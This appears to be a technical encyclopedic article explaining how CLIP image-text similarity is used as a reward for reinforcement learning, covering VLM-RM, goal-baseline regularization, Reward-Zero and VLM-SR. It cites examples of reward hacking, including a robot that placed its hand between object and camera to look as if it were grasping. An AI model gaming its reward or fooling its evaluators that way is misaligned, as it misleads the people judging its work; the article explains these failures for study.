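# CLIP-based reward models for reinforcement learning from images

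## Rewards, images and what CLIP learns

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. A programmer usually writes the rule that produces the reward. A CLIP-based reward model replaces this rule with CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI published in 2021 as a general system for matching images with text. CLIP measures how closely a camera image of the agent fits a written description of the goal, and the agent trains on the resulting number. Researchers have since used CLIP to produce rewards by scoring every frame, deciding whether a frame shows the goal, or scoring a whole episode at once.

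### A humanoid that has to kneel

In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid robot to kneel, describing the task only with the phrase "a humanoid robot kneeling". The robot's body comes from a standard test environment, which Gymnasium's *Humanoid* documentation page describes in detail.

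The *state* is everything true of the simulated world at one instant, including where each body part is, how fast it moves and which forces act on it. The *observation* is what the agent receives. It can be a list of readings (348 numbers in the current version of the environment) or, when the agent learns from images, a camera frame, which doesn't show speeds or any limb hidden behind the torso. The *action* is a set of 17 torques, one for each powered joint axis, each between −0.4 and 0.4. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, here a neural network. An *episode* is one run from the starting pose to the end, and lasts 100 steps in the kneeling experiment.

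At every step t the agent receives a reward r_t, and the *return* of the episode is the sum of these rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$g = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Rocamonde and colleagues set the discount γ to 0.95 for the humanoid, so a reward 20 steps away counts for about 36% of an immediate one. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected return, so anything the designer wanted but left out of r_t has no influence on the result.

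The simplest reward for kneeling is 1 when the humanoid kneels and 0 when it does not. Rocamonde and colleagues needed a similar criterion for the person who judged their videos: both knees touch the floor, and the robot is neither losing its balance nor kneeling in the air. Such a reward is *sparse*. An untrained policy sends roughly random torques to the joints, so the humanoid falls over and nearly every episode returns zero. The algorithm then has no signal to distinguish better failures from worse ones. A *dense* reward varies from step to step and gives credit for partial progress, such as bending the knees or lowering the hips under control. This makes learning much easier, but the reward is also much harder to design correctly. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a trade-off between the two: completion flags match the designer's intent but may be too sparse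 to train on, while the extra terms that speed up learning can bias the goal or lead to reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the reward without achieving what the designer meant.

### What it costs to say what you want

A programmer writing a dense reward for kneeling would naturally start with the angle between thigh and shin, penalizing any deviation from 90 degrees in either leg. But a humanoid lying on its back with its legs bent would get the full reward. Adding a term for an upright torso rules that out but still allows a half-squat on both feet, so the programmer adds a term for contact between knees and floor, and another for low speed, because a falling body passes through a kneeling pose on its way down. People also kneel either with their thighs vertical or sitting back on their heels. The reward should accept both, but the 90-degree target penalizes the second. Each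 term also needs a weight, and a large enough gain on one term will offset a loss on another.

The environment's default reward, for walking forward, shows the effect of such weights. Each step on which the torso stays between 1.0 and 2.0 metres high earns 5 points. Forward speed earns 1.25 points per metre per second, and there are small deductions for large torques and hard contacts. A humanoid that walks at one metre per second therefore earns about 6.25 points a step, and one that stands still earns 5. The episode also ends when the torso drops below one metre, which might well cut off a deep kneel. Even this widely used code had errors. According to Gymnasium, a bug in version 4 held the contact penalty at zero, and before version 5 the code gave the 5 points even on steps where the torso was out of range.

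Most designers arrive at a usable reward formula by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on correspondence with researchers who had trained driving agents. All eight teams that described their process had written a weighted sum, then changed the weights or terms by hand until the policy looked satisfactory. Judging a policy by eye is a weak test, and judging it by its reward is even weaker. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, only two raters, both authors on the paper, judged videos of policies, including some for the walking and crawling tasks of HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid problems. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two scripted policies reached comparable reward, one by rocking in place and the other by hopping while facing backwards,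 which is clearly not walking.

*Eureka* (2023) introduced a method that saves the programmer some of the work: a language model writes the reward as program code and revises it based on the training results. The reward is still a formula over whatever quantities the simulator exposes, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that none of the automated methods it evaluated consistently produced behaviour on HumanoidBench that was both successful and natural.

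Demonstrations remove the need for the formula, because an algorithm can copy the behaviour shown or infer a reward from it. But Christiano, Leike and colleagues note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that some behaviours are hard for a person to demonstrate, for instance on a robot with many joints and a very non-human shape. To demonstrate kneeling through the humanoid's own controls, a person would have to supply 17 torques for each of 100 steps, or 1,700 numbers. An actor could kneel in front of a camera instead, but a video contains no torques, and something must still judge how closely the robot's motion resembles the actor's. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) taught a simulated agent to backflip from one video, but needed human ratings to train the network that judged the resemblance.

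The remaining option is to ask people directly. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network then learned a reward that gives the preferred clip the higher total, while the agent trained on that reward and produced new clips to compare. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer, and the experiments with human raters used between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), uses the example of a backflip, which it describes as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". A simulated robot learned to do one from about 900 judgements, given in less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, which multiplied a backward-roll term by a weighted sum of height, motor activity and backward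 slide. They found the resulting flip much less elegant.

In that comparison, human feedback took less work than the formula, and only an hour of someone's time. But that hour covers only one behaviour. A robot that should kneel, sit in the lotus position and do the splits needs three sets of judgements, with a person available while each policy trains. Describing each behaviour in a sentence would take a few seconds, but this requires a model that can check whether an image matches the sentence.

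Any judge that works from pictures can be misled, though. In the same announcement, OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to the human evaluators to be grasping. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick lines to the scene that made depth easier to see. Some goals also can't be judged from a single picture. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes a one-legged robot that learned double backflips from 300 human judgements. An agent whose reward depended only on the current moment failed at this, because the reward has to take into account how many rotations have been completed. Kneeling is easier to judge, because a person can usually recognise it from one well-placed frame.

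### How CLIP learns from captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images they collected from the internet with their accompanying text. They first trained a network to predict the words of each caption, but it learned slowly because very different texts can accompany the same picture. They then switched to the easier problem of picking out which whole caption belongs to which image. This change alone made learning about four times as efficient as with a simpler word-predicting baseline, measured by how well the network then recognised objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

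CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder, which turns a sentence into an embedding with the same number of entries. Both encoders start with random weights. CLIP scales every embedding to unit length, so the dot product of an image embedding and a text embedding is their cosine similarity, a number from −1 to 1.

Training proceeds in batches of N image-caption pairs. The encoders embed all N images and all N captions, and the program computes the similarity of every image with every caption, which fills a table of N rows and N columns. With N = 3 it might look like this (the figures are invented):

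| | "a robot kneeling" | "a bowl of soup" | "a red car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| photo of a kneeling robot | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| photo of soup | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| photo of a red car | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.31 |

The N entries on the diagonal belong to true pairs, and the other N² − N to false ones. Each row amounts to a multiple-choice question: given this image, which of the N captions came with it? Each column poses the reverse question about a caption. Write s_ij for the similarity of image i and caption j. The loss, the quantity that training makes smaller, is the average of the errors on the two kinds of question:

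$$L_{\text{rows}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

$$L_{\text{columns}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ji}/\tau)}$$

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(L_{\text{rows}} + L_{\text{columns}}\right)$$

The fraction inside each logarithm is a softmax, which exponentiates the entries of a row or column and divides each result by the sum of the results, giving probabilities that add up to one. The loss falls as the true pair's probability rises, so training pushes each diagonal entry up relative to the others in its row and column. The loss is symmetric because it treats images and captions alike, and contrastive because it compares true pairs with false ones.

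The temperature τ controls how much a small difference in similarity matters. If two captions have similarities of 0.30 and 0.25, the softmax gives the first 67% of the probability at τ = 0.07, where Radford and colleagues started it, and more than 99% at τ = 0.01. Training adjusts τ along with the model's weights, but the researchers kept it from going below 0.01 because training became unstable otherwise. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, so the full table of similarities had more than a billion entries.

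### Classification by comparing captions

A network that can pick the right caption out of thousands can also classify images without further training, or "zero-shot". The user writes one caption for each category, such as "A photo of a dog." and "A photo of a cat.", embeds the captions and the image, applies the same softmax to the similarities, and picks the category with the highest probability. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. The best earlier zero-shot attempt reached 11.5%, with far less data and computing power.

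The wording of the text prompt affects CLIP's accuracy. Putting the category name in the template "A photo of a …" instead of using it alone raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, because captions on the internet are rarely single words. Averaging the embeddings of 80 such templates added another 3.5 points. A name alone can also be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet uses "crane" for both the machine and the bird.

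For the humanoid, the list might be "a humanoid robot kneeling", "a humanoid robot standing up" and "a humanoid robot lying down". If a frame has similarities of 0.27, 0.24 and 0.22 with these (again invented), the softmax at τ = 0.01 gives kneeling 95%. Adding a fourth caption, "a humanoid robot falling to its knees", with a similarity of 0.28 reduces kneeling to 26%, although neither the frame nor the first caption has changed. The probability measures how well a caption matches the frame relative to the other captions on the list, so it depends heavily on which captions are chosen.

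### What the loss leaves open

The bare similarity does not depend on a list, but training does not fix its overall level. Adding 0.1 to every entry in the table above leaves the loss exactly the same, because the extra amount cancels in each fraction. A similarity of 0.30 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the similarities for other images or other sentences, and cannot be read on its own as "30% done" or "probably true".

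CLIP's training loss measures progress towards a goal even less directly. Over five frames of the humanoid sinking to its knees, the similarity to "a humanoid robot kneeling" could rise evenly, stay flat and jump at the end, or peak while the robot is still in a crouch. The loss could be equally low in all three cases, provided that the training images still match their own captions. The false captions in a batch mostly describe unrelated things, like the soup and cars in the table, so CLIP can reject them without distinguishing between similar postures. A fairly smooth rise is plausible because a half-kneeling body looks somewhat like a kneeling one, but it would be a by-product of training and has to be checked for each task.

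Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP did poorly at counting objects in synthetic scenes and at recognising how far away the nearest car was. They note that people can count such objects reliably without special training. Telling whether both knees are on the floor or one is a few centimetres above it is a similar task, so there is some reason to check whether CLIP can do it.

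## The similarity of a frame to a sentence as a reward

The most direct way to use CLIP as a reward model is to reward the agent at every step with the cosine similarity between the camera frame and the goal sentence. Rocamonde and colleagues did this in 2023 and called the approach VLM-RM, for vision-language models as reward models. A year earlier, another group tried a very similar method, which did slightly worse than picking frames at random when the goals were sentences.

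### Goal images before goal sentences

In *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) looked for ways that people without robotics training could give a robot a task. The user could describe the goal with an image of the finished task in the robot's own surroundings, a photograph from the internet, a drawing or a sentence. A pretrained network (CLIP was one of three they tried) embeds the goal and the robot's camera frames, and a frame counts as close to the goal when their embeddings are similar.

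With image goals, comparing changes worked better than comparing states. The user gives two images, say a closed microwave G_0 and an open one G_f. Write X_0 for the robot's first frame, X_t for its current frame and f for the encoder. The score is then

$$\cos\big(f(X_t)-f(X_0),\; f(G_f)-f(G_0)\big)$$

The subtraction removes much of what two pictures of the same scene share, such as the colour of the kitchen, and leaves mostly the effect of opening the door.

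The main test involved no learning. Cui and colleagues had a store of frames from a simulated robot arm in a kitchen, some from successful attempts at a task and some from failed ones. A program ranked the frames by their similarity to the goal, and the researchers counted how many of the top 25 showed the task completed. CLIP's averages over the kitchen tasks were:

| Form of the goal | Top 25 frames that show the goal reached |
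|---|---|
| Images from the same simulated kitchen | 90.8% |
| Photographs from the internet | 60.7% |
| Drawings | 41.9% |
| Text | 9.8% |
| Random choice | 11.4% |

Text reached 46% on one door-opening task and 8% or less on all the others. These figures come from the easier version of the test, in which the store holds attempts at a single task. When Cui and colleagues mixed attempts at all the tasks together, the figure for internet photographs fell to 37% and text retrieved no goal frames.

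Cui and colleagues then used the similarity as a reward, with internet photographs as the goals. The learning algorithm used a fixed set of imperfect recordings and reached 90.8% of an expert's return, while plain copying of the same recordings reached 80.7%. The gain is real, but the setting is easy for a reward model because an agent confined to recordings can't seek out new frames that score well without completing the task. The scores were also sensitive to anything that blocked the view, and the researchers often had to remove the robot's arm from the picture.

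### The VLM-RM reward and its training loop

Rocamonde and colleagues went back to the sentence, and to the plain similarity of one frame. For a goal prompt l and a state s that the simulator renders as an image o(s), the reward is

$$R_{\text{CLIP}}(s)=\frac{\text{CLIP}_L(l)\cdot \text{CLIP}_I(o(s))}{\lVert \text{CLIP}_L(l)\rVert\,\lVert \text{CLIP}_I(o(s))\rVert}$$

where CLIP_L is the text encoder and CLIP_I the image encoder. Actions, speeds and earlier frames do not enter the formula, so a humanoid that is settling into a kneel and one that is falling through the same pose get the same reward for the same frame. Because the agent maximizes the discounted sum over the episode, it does best by reaching a high-scoring pose early and staying in it.

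The training loop differs from ordinary reinforcement learning only in where the reward comes from:

1. Before training, the program encodes the goal prompt once and keeps the embedding.
2. The current policy acts in the simulator. The program stores each transition (the state, the action and the next state) in a buffer of unlabelled experience.
3. When the buffer holds enough transitions for a batch, CLIP encodes the rendered frames and the program computes the cosine of each with the stored prompt embedding.
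4. The transitions, now with a reward attached, move to the replay buffer, which is the memory that the learning algorithm draws on.
5. The algorithm samples transitions from the replay buffer, updates the policy, and the loop returns to step 2.

Scoring frames in batches is much faster than scoring them one at a time, and the delay does no harm because the reward is needed only for updates, not for choosing actions. Rocamonde and colleagues used two algorithms, Deep Q-Network (DQN) and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which both learn from stored transitions. CLIP's weights stay fixed, so a score stays valid for as long as its transition remains in memory. DQN estimates the return that would follow each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate, which suits problems with a few discrete actions. SAC handles continuous actions, such as the humanoid's torques. It trains one network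 to estimate returns and another to choose actions, and adds a bonus for keeping the actions varied.

A humanoid run lasts 10 million steps, in episodes of 100 steps, so CLIP has to encode about 10 million frames. Rocamonde and colleagues used batches of 3,200 frames and spread rendering and encoding over four GPUs. SAC starts learning after 50,000 steps and then makes 100 updates for every 100 simulator steps. The program saves a copy of the policy every 128,000 steps, and the copy with the highest CLIP reward is used in the final evaluation, where a person watches it. Because the CLIP reward is used both to train the policy and to select the copy, an error in how CLIP scores some pose will go undetected in both steps.

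### Why the scores lie in a narrow band

CLIP's image-text scores use only a small part of the range from −1 to 1. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) used CLIP to grade image captions and never observed a negative similarity. The values generally ran from about 0 to about 0.4, so they multiplied them by 2.5 to spread them from 0 to 1. Within one reinforcement learning task the range should be even narrower, because every frame shows the same robot in the same surroundings and the prompt mentions the robot. If the prompt describes a kneeling humanoid, a standing one might score 0.22 and a kneeling one 0.28 (invented figures). Most of the reward would then be a constant that the agent receives whatever it does.

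*Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains this by the geometry of CLIP's embeddings. Liang and colleagues embedded 5,000 captioned photographs and measured the cosine between every pair of images and every pair of texts. The average was 0.47 for images and 0.51 for texts, although most of the pairs were unrelated. The image embeddings therefore sit in one narrow cone and the text embeddings in another. The two cones do not overlap, and their centres are 0.82 apart, where the embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1. The paper calls this separation the modality gap. On these figures, a photograph is typically more similar to an unrelated photograph than to its own caption, since 0.4 is a high score for an image and a text.

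Liang and colleagues traced the gap between image and text embeddings to two causes. First, an encoder with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and encoders with different random weights produce different cones. Second, the contrastive loss keeps the cones apart during training. When they shifted the embeddings of a trained CLIP model closer together, the loss rose, at least at the low temperature of 0.01 that CLIP ends training with. They also trained two models from scratch. In the first, which they initialized as usual, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In the second, they rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings before training, which cut the starting gap to 0.04, but training widened it to 0.75.

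The cause of the modality gap is still in dispute. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes it to contrastive training alone, because the gap still appeared in a simulation without the other proposed causes. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists several other causes proposed in the literature, including insufficient training and captions that carry less information than their images. It also reports that in two earlier attempts to narrow the gap in a trained model, performance on other tasks could drop.

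The gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings explains why the scores are low, but probably not why text failed in the kitchen experiment. Cui and colleagues compared the difference between two images with the difference between two texts, and taking differences cancels any constant offset between the two kinds of embedding. Text seems to have failed there because the direction from "closed" to "open" among CLIP's text embeddings did not align well with the same direction among its image embeddings. Better encoders may explain part of the later success with sentences, since Rocamonde and colleagues could teach kneeling only with the largest publicly available CLIP model.

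### When a constant offset matters

Suppose that every frame gets an extra reward c on top of the part that varies. In an episode of T steps, the return becomes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t (r_t + c) \;=\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t \;+\; c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

If every episode has the same length, the last term is the same for every policy, so the offset doesn't change which policy is best. With the humanoid's settings (γ = 0.95 and T = 100), the fraction is 19.9, and an offset of 0.20 adds about 4.0 to every return. The narrowness of the band can affect learning, however, because SAC weighs the reward against its bonus for varied actions. Shrinking all the differences between frames changes what the algorithm learns unless the designer also shrinks the bonus.

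When episodes can end early, T depends on the policy, so the offset can change which policy has the highest return. For example, in a task that ends on success, with the same discount and invented scores, an agent that reaches the goal in 10 steps at 0.25 a step has a return of 2.0. An agent that idles for all 100 steps at 0.20 has a return of 4.0, so training would favour it even though each of its frames scores lower. Subtracting 0.30 from every score reverses the order, giving returns of −0.4 and −2.0. In a task that ends on failure, however, the same subtraction would make training favour failure. A robot that keeps its balance for 100 steps at −0.05 would have a return of −1.0, while one that falls over after 10 steps at −0.10 would have a return of −0.8.

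*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) described this problem before CLIP existed. It studied imitation learning, where a network rewards the agent for behaving like a demonstrator. The paper's smallest example has two ordinary states and a goal. The demonstrator moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An agent that steps back from state 2 to state 1 once before going on to the goal collects the reward for the first move twice. At a discount of 0.99, this detour increases the agent's total discounted reward unless the reward for the first move is less than about 2% of the reward for the last move. Under one common reward formula, it would be 63%.

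Kostrikov and colleagues attribute the fault to the convention of implicitly assigning zero reward to the time after an episode ends. The agent then benefits from prolonging the episode if all other rewards are positive, and from ending it early if they are all negative. They therefore also learned a reward for the state after the end. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that this can still hinder learning when an episode can end in several ways and only some of them complete the task. Raw CLIP scores are almost always positive, so using them unchanged as rewards gives the agent a bonus for prolonging the episode.

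### CartPole and MountainCar

Rocamonde and colleagues first tried their reward on two classic control problems for which the true reward is known. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole hinged to its top. In MountainCar, a car in a valley has an engine too weak to climb the hill directly, so it has to roll back up the opposite slope to gather speed. Both environments normally end episodes early. According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations, an early end means success in MountainCar, where the car has reached the top, but failure in CartPole, where the pole has fallen.

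CartPole episodes normally end when the pole falls. Rocamonde and colleagues removed this ending because, as they note, any positive reward function would otherwise solve the task. Even a program that ignored the image and returned 0.2 at every step would train the agent to balance the pole, since balancing would be the only way to keep collecting reward. MountainCar episodes normally end when the car reaches the summit, so positive scores would have rewarded the agent for staying off it. They removed that ending too and made the goal an absorbing state, which the car cannot leave. A car that reaches the summit therefore keeps receiving the summit's score until the episode ends, and nothing the policy does afterwards can change its return. In the terms of Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits*, these changes rule out termination, where the task itself reaches a final state, and leave only truncation,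 where a condition outside the task, here the time limit, ends the episode.

Before any training, "Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning" plotted the CLIP reward against the variable that best describes progress in each task. For CartPole, the variable was the pole's angle and the prompt was "pole vertically upright on top of the cart". The reward peaked where the pole was upright and fell on both sides. For MountainCar, the variable was the car's horizontal position and the prompt was "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag". In the standard rendering, a bare line drawing, the maximum was roughly in the right place, but the rest of the curve was poorly shaped, so an agent in the valley would get little guidance on which way to go.

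Rocamonde and colleagues suspected that the drawing was too unlike the photographs CLIP was trained on. They gave the mountain and the car realistic textures and plotted the curve again. With these textures and goal-baseline regularization, a correction that uses a second prompt, the curve was well-shaped, rising and falling much like the hill.

The training results agreed with the plots. Agents trained for 3 million steps, with DQN for CartPole and SAC for MountainCar. They reached a 100% success rate on CartPole and on the textured MountainCar for most strengths of the correction, but no agent succeeded on the untextured MountainCar. The discount for MountainCar was 0.9999, so a reward 100 steps away still counted for 99% of its value. This helps because the car has to move away from the flag before it can reach it.

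A plot over one variable leaves out the cart's position and the car's speed, so a smooth curve does not guarantee a smooth reward elsewhere. The comparison also changed the whole look of the scene. The result is consistent with CLIP needing images that resemble photographs, but textures might equally help by making the car stand out from the hill or by making parts of the slope look different from one another. With the same prompt and physics, the reward was usable or useless depending on how the simulator drew the scene. Textures also mattered for the kneeling humanoid.

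### Projecting onto the line from baseline to goal

A frame's embedding reflects much more than the task. The background, lighting and camera angle can all change its cosine similarity to the goal sentence. Goal-baseline regularization tries to correct for this by keeping the part of the embedding related to the goal. The designer writes a second sentence, the baseline prompt, which describes the scene in its neutral state. For kneeling, the goal prompt is "a humanoid robot kneeling" and the baseline prompt is "a humanoid robot". Because the prompts differ only in the word "kneeling", the direction from the baseline embedding to the goal embedding should roughly represent kneeling.

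Let **g**, **b** and **s** be the embeddings of the goal prompt, the baseline prompt and the frame, each scaled to length one, and let L be the straight line through **b** and **g**. Rocamonde and colleagues define the reward as

$$R_{\text{CLIP-Reg}}(s)=1-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \alpha\,\text{proj}_L\mathbf{s}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{g}\big\rVert^2$$

The projection proj_L **s** is the point on the line closest to **s**. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how far to move the frame's embedding towards that point before measuring its distance from the goal. At α = 0 the embedding doesn't move, and the formula reduces to the cosine between the embedding and the goal, because the squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their cosine. At α = 1 the embedding moves all the way to the line, so the reward depends only on the position along it.

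What happens in between is easier to see after splitting the distance into a part along the line and a part at right angles to it. Let t be the frame's position along the line, with t = 0 at the baseline and t = 1 at the goal, and let d be its distance from the line. Then

$$R_{\text{CLIP-Reg}}(s)=1-\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[(1-t)^2\,\lVert\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{b}\rVert^2+(1-\alpha)^2\,d^2\Big]$$

The parameter α leaves the first term unchanged and scales down the second. It therefore controls how much reward a frame loses for differing from the prompts in ways unrelated to the change from baseline to goal.

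An invented three-dimensional example shows the effect. Let **b** = (1, 0, 0) and **g** = (0.8, 0.6, 0), and let the third dimension represent something irrelevant, such as background clutter. State A is neutral, with embedding (1, 0, 0). State B is the goal pose in front of a distracting background, with embedding (0.48, 0.36, 0.8). The plain cosine with **g** is 0.80 for A and 0.60 for B, so an agent trained on it would learn to stay in the neutral state.

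For the projection, **g** − **b** is (−0.2, 0.6, 0), with a squared length of 0.4. State A lies on the line at t = 0, so its reward is 1 − 0.4/2 = 0.80 whatever the value of α. State B lies at t = 0.8, and its nearest point on the line is (0.84, 0.48, 0). Its squared distance from the line is 0.784, nearly all of it due to the background. The rewards are:

| α | State A (neutral) | State B (goal pose, distracting background) |
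|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.894 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.992 |

Above α = 0.3 the goal pose scores higher. But full projection can also give a high reward to a state far from the goal. State C, at (0, 0.333, 0.943), is almost all background and has a cosine of only 0.20 with the goal, but it lies at t = 1, so at α = 1 it gets a perfect reward of 1. An agent that found such a state would have no reason to leave it. Rocamonde and colleagues caution more mildly that the direction between two prompts may not capture everything relevant. They tune α and found most intermediate values better than either extreme.

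Goal-baseline regularization can also reduce the effect of the modality gap. Both prompts are texts, so the line between them lies among the text embeddings, while the frames lie some distance away among the image embeddings. Much of that displacement is probably at right angles to the line, so it would be part of d, and a larger α would remove more of it. This changes the level of the reward, so scores computed with different values of α can't be compared directly. The method resembles the delta features of Cui and colleagues, which also use a direction of change, but delta features measure change from the robot's own first frame, while goal-baseline regularization uses a sentence as its starting point.

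The evidence that regularization helps is mixed. It clearly improved the shape of the reward curve in textured MountainCar, but made little difference on CartPole, where plain cosine similarity already worked. On the kneeling task, Rocamonde and colleagues compared the rewards with a person's labels of which frames showed kneeling. Regularization improved the agreement for every size of CLIP model they tried, more so for the small models. They trained their successful humanoid policies without regularization (α = 0).

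Rocamonde and colleagues also tried the correction on the three humanoid tasks that had failed: hands on hips, arms crossed and standing on one leg. The results at α = 0.2 were about the same as at 0, and those at 0.4 and 0.6 were worse. The researchers suggest that large models may benefit less from the correction, or that the benefit may be too small to show up in a trained agent's behaviour. They lacked the resources for the human evaluation needed to decide between these explanations. A simpler explanation seems likely for the two arm poses. If CLIP hardly distinguishes crossed arms from hanging ones, as they suspect, their embeddings differ very little in any direction, so removing the background can't do much to separate them.

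### Adding the score to a hand-written reward

Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, use a different correction and ask less of CLIP. Instead of a baseline sentence they take the episode's first frame, s_0, and penalize the agent for still looking like it. Their score for a frame, which they call its potential, is

$$\Phi(s)=0.7\,\cos\big(f_I(s),f_T(g)\big)-0.3\,\cos\big(f_I(s),f_I(s_0)\big)$$

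where f_I and f_T are CLIP's image and text encoders and g is the goal prompt, for example "The cabinet drawer is fully open". The first term is the VLM-RM reward with a weight. The second compares an image with an image, so it needs no second prompt and involves no modality gap.

The goal term has more than twice the weight of the term for departure from the start, but the two cosines vary over different ranges. For example, if opening a drawer raises the similarity to the prompt from 0.22 to 0.26 and lowers the similarity to the first frame from 1.00 to 0.90 (invented figures), the first term adds 0.028 to the potential and the second adds 0.030. Much of the signal may therefore come from something in the picture having changed. That helps when the intended change is the only large one possible, but a robot that knocked over the cabinet would also gain from the second term.

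The complete reward has two parts:

$$R = r_{\text{base}} + \beta\,\sigma(\Phi_t)\,\big(1+\max(0,\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1})\big), \qquad \sigma(\Phi)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\Phi-\tau)}}$$

The base reward is either the potential or its change since the last step. Using the change cancels any constant offset. The reward also includes a bonus with weight β that switches on smoothly as the potential passes a threshold τ, and grows slightly when the potential is still rising. Zhang and colleagues recommend τ = 0.7 and k = 10.

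That threshold is hard to reconcile with raw CLIP scores. If the similarity to the prompt stays below about 0.4, the potential cannot exceed 0.28 and σ is at most about 0.015, so the bonus would hardly ever apply. The threshold makes more sense for the version of the potential that the paper defines first, in which a language model describes the frame and the program compares that description with the text of the goal. Zhang and colleagues dropped that version for training because captioning takes about 2 seconds a frame and CLIP about 5 milliseconds, and because CLIP did slightly better in their small test of whether the score rises with progress. The paper also gives two recommended values for the weight β, 0.5 in the description of the method and 0.1 in the experiments that vary it.

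The training experiment used a task from ManiSkill, a collection of simulated robot tasks, in which the four-legged robot ANYmal-C has to walk to a target. The baseline agent learned from ManiSkill's hand-written dense reward with PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. A second agent used the same settings but added the Reward-Zero score to the hand-written reward. Over 2 million steps, the second agent reached a higher success rate and a higher total reward, and its training was steadier, with smaller swings in the error of its return estimates.

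A β of 0.1 did better than the other two values tested, 0.05 and 0.2. Computing the score every 25 steps gave a slightly higher final reward than computing it every 50, so 25 is the default. The paper nevertheless presents CLIP's speed as a way to give feedback at every step.

The "Zero" in *Reward-Zero* refers to the absence of hand-crafted rewards, yet the agent in this experiment had one throughout. That reward already guided the robot to its target, so the CLIP score could speed up learning even if it was too inaccurate to define the task. Rocamonde and colleagues tested their score more stringently, since their humanoid had no other reward to learn from. *Reward-Zero* also shows training curves only for the walking task, where success means a large, visible change of position, and not for finer manipulation tasks such as inserting a peg, where it reports a noisier CLIP signal.

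## Deciding that a goal has been reached

A humanoid in a deep crouch looks a lot like a kneeling one, so it receives a similarity reward at every step while it holds the crouch. But deciding whether it is kneeling requires a yes-or-no answer, and in some tasks similarity is a poor guide to that answer. For example, a picture of a robot's hand around a cup on a table is almost identical to one with the cup two centimetres higher, but only the second shows a lifted cup. Two pictures of lifted cups taken in different kitchens may have very little else in common.

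Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, used CLIP to decide whether a goal has been reached. Their method, which later papers call VLM-SR, gives a reward of 1 when CLIP's scores indicate that the frame shows the goal, and 0 otherwise. They wanted to train a single agent to pursue thousands of goals, each given as a sentence, so they had a long list of other goals to compare each frame with, which VLM-RM lacks.

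### From similarities to a reward of 1 or 0

The program embeds the new frame o and computes its cosine similarity to the goal prompt l and to a set of negative prompts, which describe other tasks in the same environment. A softmax with temperature τ turns these similarities into a probability for the goal prompt:

$$p(o,l)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(o),g(l))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{l'}\exp\big(\cos(f(o),g(l'))/\tau\big)}$$

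Here f is the image encoder, g is the text encoder, and the sum runs over the goal prompt and all the negatives. The reward is 1 if p exceeds a threshold β and 0 if it does not. The episode ends as soon as the reward is 1, or when time runs out.

Apart from the threshold, this is CLIP's ordinary zero-shot classification. The threshold makes it stricter by requiring the goal prompt to beat the other prompts by a margin. The constant offset that causes trouble for raw CLIP scores cancels in the softmax, and an agent that idles receives no reward. With a discount factor below one, the agent does best by reaching the goal quickly. However, the reward is sparse again, so an untrained agent learns nothing until it happens to produce a frame that passes the threshold.

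Some invented similarities show how the probability behaves:

| Similarity to the goal prompt | Similarities to the negative prompts | τ | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.27, 0.26, 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| 0.30 | 0.27, 0.26, 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 0.30 | 0.295, 0.27, 0.26, 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| 0.20 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

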